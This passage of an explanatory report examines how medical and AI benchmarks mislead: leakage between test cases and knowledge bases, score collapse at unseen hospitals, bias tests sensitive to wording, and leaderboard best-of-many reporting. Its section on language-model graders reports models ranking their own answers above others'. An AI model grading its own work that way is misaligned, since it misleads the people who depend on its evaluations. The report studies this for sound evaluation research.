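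The leakage could also affect comparisons between different kinds of software. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) tested programs on 5,213 cases from Phenopacket Store. Exomiser, a diagnostic program that compares patients with disease profiles, ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview. That model dates from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

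The cases came from 726 publications, and Exomiser may have had evidence from many of them in its profiles. The language models may have been trained on the same reports, which would have helped them too. Reese and colleagues list incomplete descriptions of symptoms among their study's limitations, but not this overlap. Their figures don't show whether it changed the ranking. Rerunning Exomiser with each patient's report removed would show how much its score depends on the overlap.

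The overlap may also become more direct. Danis and colleagues report that the Monarch Initiative, which develops HPO, is updating how it builds disease profiles so that it can use phenopackets. If those phenopackets include files from Phenopacket Store, the test cases themselves will become part of the knowledge base.

### Using these tests on other benchmarks

Neither experiment can show how common these faults are. The first examined a single dataset. The second selected cases whose reports had visibly entered HPO, so its average effect applies to those cases and not to clinical benchmarks in general. Other researchers can reuse the tests if the necessary data still exist.

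The file-only test requires the original files. PneumoniaMNIST, a newer benchmark, consists of the same 5,856 Kermany images, cropped and resized to a standard format, with 624 for testing. This standardization hides the differences that a file-only classifier could use, but traces of them may remain in the pixels, so a clean file-only result on PneumoniaMNIST would not prove that the shortcut had gone. A partition classifier could still be used there because it works from the pictures.

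Researchers can remove a source from a knowledge base only if each entry cites its sources. HPO's entries do, so Ahmed and colleagues could delete one report and leave the rest in place. A language model has no such citations, so researchers can't delete a single case report from it in the same way. The closest substitute is to test the model, without internet access, on cases published after its training data ends.

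A partition classifier also cannot detect a fault that the training and test cases share, because it only detects differences between them. If somebody pooled the Kermany images and split them again at random by patient, the classifier's AUROC would fall to nearly 0.5 and the benchmark would appear to have improved, but the file shortcut would then work on most of the test images.

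## Results when test patients come from other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that supplied none of its training data. It may reveal faults that a benchmark's training and test cases share, such as the file shortcut in re-split Kermany images. Scores usually fall in these tests, sometimes below those of a program that does nothing, but they can also rise.

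### The 2019 sepsis challenge

Six years before its competition on Chagas disease, PhysioNet held one on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The programs are long outdated, but the comparison between hospitals is still useful because the organisers kept one hospital's data hidden until the end. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes how, every hour, a program received up to 40 facts about a patient in intensive care, such as heart rate and laboratory results, and had to decide whether to raise an alarm.

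The organisers published the records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (hospital A) and Emory (hospital B). They hid the records of another 24,819 patients from A, B and an unnamed third US system (hospital C). During the contest, teams received scores only for hidden patients at A. Each team then chose one program, which the organisers ran once on all the hidden patients.

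An alarm earned credit if it came between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it, with the most credit at 6 hours before. False alarms cost a little, and silence cost more and more from 6 hours before onset. The organisers added up the points over all hours and patients and rescaled the total:

$$U=\frac{\text{program's points}-\text{points for never raising an alarm}}{\text{best possible points}-\text{points for never raising an alarm}}.$$

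A perfect program scores 1 and a silent one scores 0. By this measure, a hospital would be better off with no program than with one that scores below 0.

Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the scores of all 88 programs that ran successfully. They count 22,761 hidden records, fewer than the original paper does. The table shows the five highest-scoring prize-eligible programs and two others.

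| Program | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All hidden patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (winner) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Sepsyd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| Separatrix | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| FlyingBubble | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| CTL-Team | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| RadAsadi | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 | 0.323 |
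| Organisers' example | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 | 0.159 |

At hospital C, 74 of the 88 programs scored below zero. The organisers had provided a simple statistical model as an example of how to enter, and it scored higher there than all five leading programs.

Ordinary overfitting explains only a small part of the fall. The winner had scored 0.541 and 0.524 on the published records from A and B, so it lost about 0.1 on new patients at the same hospitals and more than 0.55 when tested at C. Tuning to the feedback from A is also an unlikely cause, because the winner did equally well at B, which gave no feedback.

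Most of this did not show in the overall score because, judging by the published figures, hospital C carried only about 13% of the weight. If the three hospitals had counted equally, the winner would have scored 0.248 and Sepsyd 0.254.

Ranking the programs by AUROC gave nearly the same order at A and C (rank correlation 0.938, where 1 means identical order), but ranking them by utility score gave unrelated orders (−0.033). The utility score depends on the alarm threshold and AUROC doesn't, so thresholds that suited A and B may have been wrong for C. The programs may also have been worse at ranking patients by risk at C, because the AUROC correlation would stay high if every program's AUROC fell by a similar amount.

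Reyna and Clifford also found that the programs tended to make the same mistakes at C. The teams had worked separately, so these mistakes probably came from their shared training data or from the records at C. Reyna and Clifford then combined programs by vote, raising an alarm at C only if all but one of the chosen programs agreed. The combination did modestly better than the individual programs, which is consistent with those programs raising too many false alarms. However, a program that hardly ever raised an alarm would also have beaten most entries at C.

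The organisers had checked that most variables, taken one at a time, had similar distributions at the three hospitals. Reyna and Clifford caution that combinations of variables may still have differed so much that no program could have done well at C without data from there. They add that the programs whose performance did carry over to C were weak. RadAsadi is a partial exception, since it scored above zero at C and came within 0.04 of the winner overall, but with 88 programs, one such result could be luck.

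### Skin lesions

Accuracy fell similarly in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's 2019 challenge, though not only because the hospital changed. Programs had to diagnose skin lesions from dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs taken under special lighting. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the share of images classified correctly for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more varied images.

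The training data already included images from Barcelona, according to *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, which describes one of the entries. The test set also had an "unknown" category that was absent from training. That category held 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026).

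An extra category can lower balanced accuracy a lot. Suppose a program averages 82.0% over the eight diagnoses it was trained on, and the test adds a ninth category that it can never predict. Its balanced accuracy drops to $\tfrac{8}{9}\times 82.0\%=72.9\%$, although its accuracy on the other eight is unchanged. If only the more varied images included the new category, this could account for about 9 of the 23 points lost.

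The new category is still a fair test, because clinics see conditions that no training set covers. Combalia and colleagues found that the top 25 programs classified as malignant 47.1% of images from categories missing from their training data, which in a clinic would mean many needless biopsies. Few studies in this field are prospective, meaning that they follow new patients. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI did about as well as expert dermatologists, but only 3 of the 53 studies it included were prospective.

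### Systems already in use

AI systems entered in contests may never be used on patients. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked at systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. They started with 296,499 articles on AI published between 1998 and January 2024 in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. A language model trained to sort abstracts picked out 6,188 about clinical decision support, and another picked out 510 about systems in practice. The researchers checked the selected studies by hand and dropped 339 that lacked details of the patients or of performance, leaving 171 studies that covered 209,772 patients.

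| Where the test took place | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |

Within each study, the AI and the clinicians judged the same cases, so comparing results across a row is fair. Comparing results down a column is weaker, because the studies tested different systems on different diseases. The categories also overlap, since a model built in Shanghai and tested in Beijing stays in the same country but changes city, and so fits both.

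The nonsignificant difference in the second row does not show that AI and clinicians were equally good. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the P value, runs from AI being 8 points worse than clinicians to 4 points better. The 5.6-point advantage in the first row lies outside that range, so AI's advantage probably does shrink at other hospitals, but AI could be somewhat better or clearly worse than clinicians there.

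Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that a system that only matches clinicians could still help where specialists are scarce, but there is little evidence of a match in the places that most need the help. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was 76.7% accurate and clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not significant, but the review included only about eight groups of patients from those countries and none from low-income countries. It also included few systems built on large language models, so its figures may not apply to them.

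### Higher scores in Hanoi

Scores are sometimes higher at a new hospital. Krones trained networks on the official NIH training set in 14 configurations, which differed in network type and earlier training data. Eight had a higher AUROC on X-rays from Hanoi than on the NIH test set, though two were higher by less than 0.01. The table shows the configuration with the best result in Hanoi, which was trained on everyday photographs and then on unlabelled Boston X-rays before the NIH set.

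| Test set | Scans | Source of the labels | Scans with edema | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, Bethesda | 25,596 | software | 3.6% | 0.820 |
| Stanford, large set | 38,240 | software | 26% | 0.749 |
| Stanford, small set | about 200 | radiologists | 19% | 0.861 |
| San Juan, Spain | 1,861 | doctors | 0% | 0.900 |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | five radiologists' consensus | 0% | 0.914 |

The averages do not cover the same findings. Krones chose five: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and effusion. The Hanoi average can cover at most four of these, because the Hanoi scans include no cases of edema and AUROC can't be calculated for a finding that no patient has.

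This mismatch cannot explain the gap. For the other four findings to average 0.914 on the NIH test set as well, the AUROC for edema would have to be

$$5\times 0.820-4\times 0.914\approx 0.44,$$

which is worse than guessing. Other networks had an AUROC of about 0.84 for edema on the same test set, so leaving it out would probably make the gap slightly wider.

Krones suggests that differences in disease frequency, in how the hospitals recorded the images and in data quality contribute to the gap. The unusual make-up of the official NIH test set may account for part of it too, since Krones's validation scans from the same hospital also gave higher scores. The labels may also play a part, since in this configuration the three test sets labelled by doctors all gave higher scores than the two labelled by software.

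The two Stanford sets come from the same hospital, yet the network's AUROC differed by 0.11 between them, more than it did between Bethesda and Hanoi. The labels differed between the two sets, but so did the share of scans with atelectasis (34% in the small set and 15% in the large one), so case mix may have contributed.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger comparison and found that performance usually fell on patients from other hospitals. They trained seven types of network on each of four collections, from NIH, Boston, Stanford and San Juan, and tested each network on all four. A ResNet101 trained on NIH scans had an AUROC of 0.913 on other NIH patients, 0.895 in San Juan, 0.506 in Boston and 0.510 at Stanford.

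The results near 0.5 are surprisingly bad, because Krones's networks, also trained on X-rays with NIH labels, scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the large Stanford set. The two studies covered partly different findings and prepared the images differently, so some of the loss that Rafferty and Rajan measured may come from their own procedure. In both studies, NIH-trained networks of every type did better in San Juan than at Stanford. An external score therefore depends heavily on which hospital supplied the test images.

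Thresholds also failed to transfer between hospitals in this experiment. A ResNet50 trained on Stanford scans detected 84% of positive cases at Stanford and correctly labeled 79% of negative cases as negative, averaged over the findings. In Boston, with the same thresholds, it detected 90% of positive cases but correctly labeled only 32% of negative cases.

### Benchmarks that separate populations on purpose

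Some benchmarks deliberately test models on patients who differ from those in the training data. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, is a collection of tests from several fields in which the training and test data differ. In its main medical task, models are trained to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and then tested on slides from a different hospital.

BEDS-Bench applies the idea to intensive care records. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021), in *BEDS-Bench*, combined records of adults and newborns from Boston with records from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. They divided the patients in three ways:

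- Boston adults, Boston newborns and Chinese children
- Boston women and girls, and Boston men and boys
- Boston adults in five age bands

A model is trained on one group and then predicts deaths or long stays for held-out patients from that group and from each of the others. Its score on its own group is the baseline for measuring how much performance drops on the others. All the learning methods tested generally did poorly on groups not used in training.

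Testing a model trained on elderly adults on newborns can be useful, even though no sensible hospital would use it that way. Avati and colleagues accept that good predictions may be too much to expect in such cases. They ask instead that the model do no worse than guessing, that its stated probabilities stay accurate, and that its confidence drop when its predictions get worse, because a wrong prediction is safer when the model has low confidence in it.

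BEDS-Bench states how its training and test patients differ, so its results can support a claim even though the differences are as large as any in ChestX-ray14. A reader can see how much performance a model trained on Boston men lost on Boston women, and decide whether that matters for a particular use. When a difference is undeclared, readers mistake the score for an estimate of performance on patients like those in training. They also cannot use it as evidence about a different population, because they do not know what that population is or how well the model would have done without the change.

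The sepsis organisers disclosed only part of the difference. They stated that C was a new hospital and reported its scores separately, so readers can see the fall. But they did not identify the hospital, which leaves other hospitals little basis for judging whether they resemble it.

Even when a paper states how its test patients differ from its training patients, its results support claims only about the populations tested. Thousands of patients from hospital C give a precise score for C, but they represent only one hospital. If scores vary between hospitals with a standard deviation $s$, the average over $K$ randomly chosen hospitals has a standard error of at least $s/\sqrt{K}$, however many patients each hospital supplies. A single outside hospital is not enough to estimate $s$.

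### What a fall in the score cannot identify

When a model is used at a new hospital, the patients, equipment, labelling and care all change at once. The sepsis challenge shows how hard it is to separate the effects of these changes. Hospital C, the hidden hospital, had different patients and record software. Its staff may also have ordered laboratory tests at different times or for different reasons. Reyna and colleagues note that programs that had learned how one hospital collected its data did particularly badly at Hospital C.

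Differences in care between hospitals can even change the labels. The organisers set the onset of sepsis partly by when clinicians first gave antibiotics or took blood cultures. If a program raises its alarm 6 hours before doctors at hospital A order cultures, and this order sets the recorded onset, the program earns the maximum credit. If doctors at another hospital order cultures for an identical patient 10 hours sooner, the same alarm comes 4 hours after the recorded onset and earns nothing, even though the program is no worse at recognising sepsis.

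The reference values described earlier can help separate a change in case mix from errors in the model. However, they require predicted risks, and the sepsis programs were scored on yes-or-no alarms. Using the reference values also means assuming that the recorded outcomes are correct, so a change in labelling would look like a fault in the model.

Finding the cause requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. Relabelling a sample of the large Stanford set, for example, would change the labels but not the scans. BEDS-Bench comes closer to such a comparison when it trains on men and tests on women from the same hospital than when it trains on Boston adults and tests on Chinese children. The hospital needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy. It can reset a badly placed threshold using a modest number of local cases, but if the labels are at fault, changing the model to fit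 them could make it worse for patients.

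## Experiments in which the test design or the grader changes the verdict

Partiality in a test is easier to study than the effects of a change of hospital, because researchers can keep the models and subject matter fixed and change only how they ask the questions, grade the answers or choose which scores to publish. Most of these experiments use language models. Many concern social bias, a model's tendency to stereotype people or treat them unequally, and tests for social bias can give biased measurements themselves.

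### Wording and task in tests for social bias

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight language models on 200 statements of stereotypes about ethnicity, age, disability and other traits. In the main experiment, they combined each statement with 401 prompts, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the tone and the wording, and collected 641,600 responses. A smaller experiment varied only the wording, using five equivalent questions to ask whether the model agreed with a statement. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement.

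Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. On a subset of 320 pairs, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests, so rewording added about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 7.5). Each model's overall score still varied by 5 to 14 points depending on the wording. The order of the models mostly stayed the same. Compared with the ranking over all five wordings, four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the other reversed four.

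Changing the task changed the order more. Gan and colleagues rewrote the 200 statements in the style of four existing benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 pairs changed places at least once. Near-ties explain little of this, since eight of the nine still reversed when the team counted differences under one point as ties. However, only five of the reversals were statistically clear.

The result also depends on which part of a response is scored. When the models had to choose an answer and explain it, 61.5% of the choices matched the stereotype, but only 33.3% of the explanations endorsed it. Neither figure is definitive, because a forced choice doesn't necessarily express agreement, and the explanations were classified by other language models, whose labels matched people's about three quarters of the time on a deliberately difficult sample.

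Using many prompts makes a test's result depend much less on any one of them, and it need not require more responses. With 200 responses per model, a test that used a single prompt differed from the score over all 360 comparable prompts by an average of 10.6 points. Spreading the 200 responses at random over prompts and statements reduced this error to 1.9 points. The single-prompt test had covered every statement, so its error came from the prompt, and adding more statements would not have removed it. Both errors are measured against an average over the researchers' own prompts, which may not resemble the questions people ask in practice.

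Established methods of measuring social bias can also disagree with each other. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five language models by three methods:

- BBQ, which asks multiple-choice questions and counts correct answers
- a grader, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored replies to about 350 loaded questions from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (unbiased)
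- a tone test, which changed only the nationality or gender in a prompt and measured how much more positive or negative the reply became

For nationality, the smaller of two Llama models ranked last on BBQ, second with the grader, and third on tone. For gender, Google's Flan-T5 ranked first with the grader and last on tone.

Individual answers suggest why. In one BBQ question, a host who invited a British friend and an Iranian friend wishes that only the Iranian had come, because the other was rude. When asked who was a rude guest, the Llama model replied that the question was not answerable. BBQ counts that reply as an error, and Berrayana and colleagues took errors as a sign of bias, although the reply stereotypes nobody. The grader was also inconsistent. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5 answered "They are competitive" and scored 7, while a Llama model that called the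 obsession complex and listed several causes scored 5, below the cutoff of 6 for an unbiased answer.

The experiment shows that "least biased" can mean different things on tests that are all presented as measures of social bias. It can't show how often rankings conflict, because it covered only five models, all now old, and didn't compare the rankings statistically.

### Names on job applications and patient records

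A study of charitable aid reported that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If that held generally, whether a model looked biased for or against a group could depend on the test's format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or patient cases in each field and attached names that suggest a race and gender. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

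The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. To check whether the test could detect unequal treatment, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero.

The triage evidence is therefore stronger for ratings than for rankings. A name suggesting a Black patient changed the average rating by 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.021, so any effect on ratings is very small. For rankings, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.23 positions, more than three times the largest gap in the aid study, so it may have missed a smaller penalty.

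Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the difference between the order effect and that effect was not statistically clear, so the paper's title claims more than this comparison supports. Asking for the decision as a software command made no detectable difference.

A mistake in the test produced one large apparent effect. In a reworded version of the hiring task, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names 3.43, a gap of 0.42 points. The researchers found that their schedule had assigned weaker applications to Black names. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones assigned to White names. On the same applications, the rewording made almost no difference. This is the same case-mix problem found in the clinical benchmarks, and describing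 the test as "identical applications with different names" would have hidden it.

Rewording mattered in Gan and colleagues' experiment but not in this one, perhaps because Gan and colleagues measured the share of stereotypes that a model agrees with, while this experiment measured the difference between groups' ratings. A wording that makes a model more inclined to agree can raise that share directly, but a wording that raises every group's ratings by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged.

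### Models that grade their own answers

A language model that grades its own answers highly may be favouring itself, or its answers may be better. Counting wins can't distinguish the two. In Ansari and colleagues' medical experiment, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other graders also ranked Opus first overall.

To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed and changed the grader. If $r_k$ is the rank that grader $k$ gives to an answer written by model $j$, the self-preference of model $j$ on that question is

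$$D_j=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k-r_j,$$

the average rank from the other seven graders minus the rank from the model itself. Low ranks are good, so a positive value means that the model favoured its own answer. The first two columns below follow from the published averages.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
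| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Self-preference changed the final order. With all eight graders counted, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth, but they swap places if each model's vote for itself is removed. A benchmark that used Sol as its only grader would be far more distorted, because each model on this panel supplies only one vote in eight.

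Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference comes from the grader's uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it, and may then pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own. Then they replaced the grader's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the grader was to choose its own answer over the rival's than to choose the replacement over the rival's.

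On a general knowledge test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%, leaving a self-preference of 19 points. The same subtraction reduced the figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 35.5% to 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained on average.

That result comes from older models, but uncertainty might explain some of the medical figures too. A grader that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. Qwen3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers, so random errors in its grading would move them up, which could explain its small self-preference. Random errors can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference. The other graders ranked Sol's answers at 4.7, so random errors would have left them near the middle, but Sol ranked them at 1.7.

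A third approach compares the grader's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls these "gold judgments" and defines self-preference as the score a model gives its own answer minus the gold score. This measure depends on the gold judgments being accurate. According to Roytburg and colleagues, who reused the data, they were majority votes of three other language models, which may share faults with the grader.

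Hiding who wrote each answer did little to reduce self-preference in the medical experiment. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, which were hidden in the main results, for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found nearly the opposite. Self-preference disappeared under blind grading. Labelling an answer as the grader's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

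The tasks probably explain the difference. Chae and colleagues had models grade selections rather than written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. A medical answer has a style and a typical structure, and reflects a judgement about what matters. The model that wrote it may favour the same features when grading. The labels used by Chae and colleagues also explicitly identified the model's own answers, whereas a model shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognise that the name refers to itself.

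Other safeguards also failed to eliminate self-preference. Ansari and colleagues presented the answers in random order and gave the graders five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. On a sample of 100 questions, self-preference was 1.26 positions without the criteria, about the same as with them. When the models interviewed simulated patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the graders saw.

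Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling of length, even after adjustment for which model wrote them. This does not prove a fault in the grading, because longer answers may contain more useful information. However, Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some graders gave high scores to long answers to unrelated questions.

Replacing the grader with a model from the same company may not help. On average, graders ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 positions higher than other companies' graders did, though this average includes the grader's own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found graders favouring models that behave like them, even when the graders had not written the answers. This matters for medicine because OpenAI's models are the most common graders in studies of medical AI, according to a review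 that Ansari and colleagues cite. OpenAI's two models had the strongest self-preference of the eight, although many published benchmarks must have used earlier versions.

### Benchmarks that a model helped to write

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the questions or the answer key. Suppose a model writes 100 medical questions and gets 10 of the answers wrong. If it later takes the test and gives the same answers, it scores 100%, although only 90 are correct. A better model that answers 95 correctly, including the 10 where the key is wrong, scores 85%. MedCalc-Bench had this kind of risk because GPT-4 extracted the facts used for the benchmark's answer key.

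Even when the answer key is correct, a model that writes the test questions may gain an advantage by choosing topics it handles well or phrasing questions in a way it finds easy to interpret. Berrayana and colleagues used a language model to write the loaded questions and Llama 3.1 70B to grade the replies. Llama was also one of the five models tested. Because no other model graded the same replies, the design can't show whether Llama gained from being both grader and test subject.

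A crossed experiment could measure how much a model gains from being tested on questions it wrote. Several models would each write a set of questions, and every model would answer every set. Suppose one model scores 90% on its own set and 80% on the others, while its competitors score 85% on that set and 80% on the others. The set is 5 points easier, so the writer's advantage is the other 5 points of its 10-point gain. If the advantage disappeared after physicians corrected the answer keys, the likely cause would be mistakes the model had made in both its key and its test answers. If the advantage remained, the choice or phrasing of the questions would be a better explanation.

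### Publishing the best of many tries

A test with fair questions and fair graders can still favour companies that take it many times and publish only their best score. Suppose that a measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The average error of a single try is zero. With two equally good models, the chance that at least one score is too high is 3/4, so the better score is too high by an average of $\tfrac34\times 10-\tfrac14\times 10=5$ points. With $N$ tries, the average error of the best is

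$$10\,(1-2^{1-N}),$$

which is 7.5 points for three tries and nearly 10 for ten, although none of the models is any better than the others.

Real errors are closer to a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising with more tries. On average, the best of 2 tries is 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of 10 is 1.5 too high, and the best of 27 is 2.0 too high.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. By examining comparisons between anonymous models, the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google had 10 over the three months they examined, and academic laboratories had none. The public leaderboard did not show how many variants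 a company had chosen not to release, or their scores.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, without telling the site, to see how much extra tries could raise a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high.

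Arena replied, correctly, that the gap is ordinary noise because the two intervals overlap. This does not answer the objection, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes the better of two scores. Arena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tries with 3,000 votes each.

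The operators' note *Feedback on Figure 7* explains part of the disagreement. Variants of a model may differ in real quality, and the simulation combined the gain from choosing a better variant with the gain from choosing a lucky one. The operators think helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. Two versions of another model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap large enough that some of it was probably real. But companies with fewer tries are less likely to find a better version, and the version that the site's voters prefer may not be the best for other uses.

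Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that any developer may test several variants if the site has capacity, and that it published rules for this in March 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the researchers' main point was that companies could hide the scores of losing variants, and he was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address it.

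In May 2025, the site, then called LMArena, promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release. New votes help because nobody selected the model for doing well on them, but they only shrink the error if the old votes still count. A score that was 10 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be 6 points too high after 2,000 more. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

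Singh and colleagues also described unequal access to the site's data, estimating that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its grader, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

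Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a lucky high score is less likely among 27 of them than among 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants call for the same statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even without private testing.

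Even a leaderboard that records every try would overstate how good its top model is, because the model at the top of a long list is likely to be there partly through luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and estimates the size of the effect by repeatedly drawing new samples of the test tasks and ranking the models again.

### How far this carries over to clinical tests

Reporting only the best of several programs inflates measured accuracy on any test, especially on small clinical test sets. With 200 patients, the measured accuracy of a program that is right 85% of the time has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. A developer who tried 27 unrelated programs, all this good, and reported the best would claim about 90%. The sepsis organisers limited this inflation by running one program per team, once, on the hidden patients. A developer who tests on a public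 dataset such as ChestX-ray14 has no such limit, and readers can't learn from a description of the dataset how many versions the developer tried.

The results on wording and graders apply more narrowly. An X-ray classifier receives no question, and scoring it against fixed labels requires no grader. Its score can still depend on how researchers set it up, as with the alarm thresholds on the Kermany images. Language models that answer clinical questions in free text are much closer to the systems in these experiments, but only Ansari and colleagues tested graders on medical answers, and Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test used 12 invented cases. Gan and colleagues studied stereotypes, so the 10.6-point error from using a single prompt should not be applied to a test of diagnosis.

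In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers three positions higher than the other graders did, even though it saw anonymous answers in random order and followed written criteria. A benchmark's documentation could therefore describe these safeguards truthfully and still give readers false confidence in the grading. A hospital can check for this bias by having models from several companies grade the same answers and excluding each model's grades for its own. It would still need physicians to grade a sample, because the models can agree and all be wrong.

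## What benchmarks contain and what their documentation leaves out

Most people who quote a benchmark score haven't looked at the test cases. They rely on the documentation, which is the makers' paper, release page or data card. Researchers who surveyed many benchmarks found large gaps both in what they contain and in what their makers disclose. Some kinds of partiality would stay hidden even if the documentation were entirely true.

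### Health questions from the public

About a third of US adults use AI tools for health information or advice. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined six public benchmarks to see which kinds of health question developers can test for. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled most of the queries in 16 fields, including the age of the person concerned, the topic, the language and the level of risk. The researchers excluded 1,327 queries that seemed to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707. Of these, 89.0% were labelled "adult", 96.4% were in English, 72.7% were low-risk and 91.9% were standalone messages.

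| Benchmark | Source of the queries | Queries | Aged 65 or over | Single messages | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | search engines | 3,173 | 0.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| MashQA | search engines | 3,490 | 0.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| MedRedQA | medical forum | 5,081 | 2.3% | 99.8% | 32.3% |
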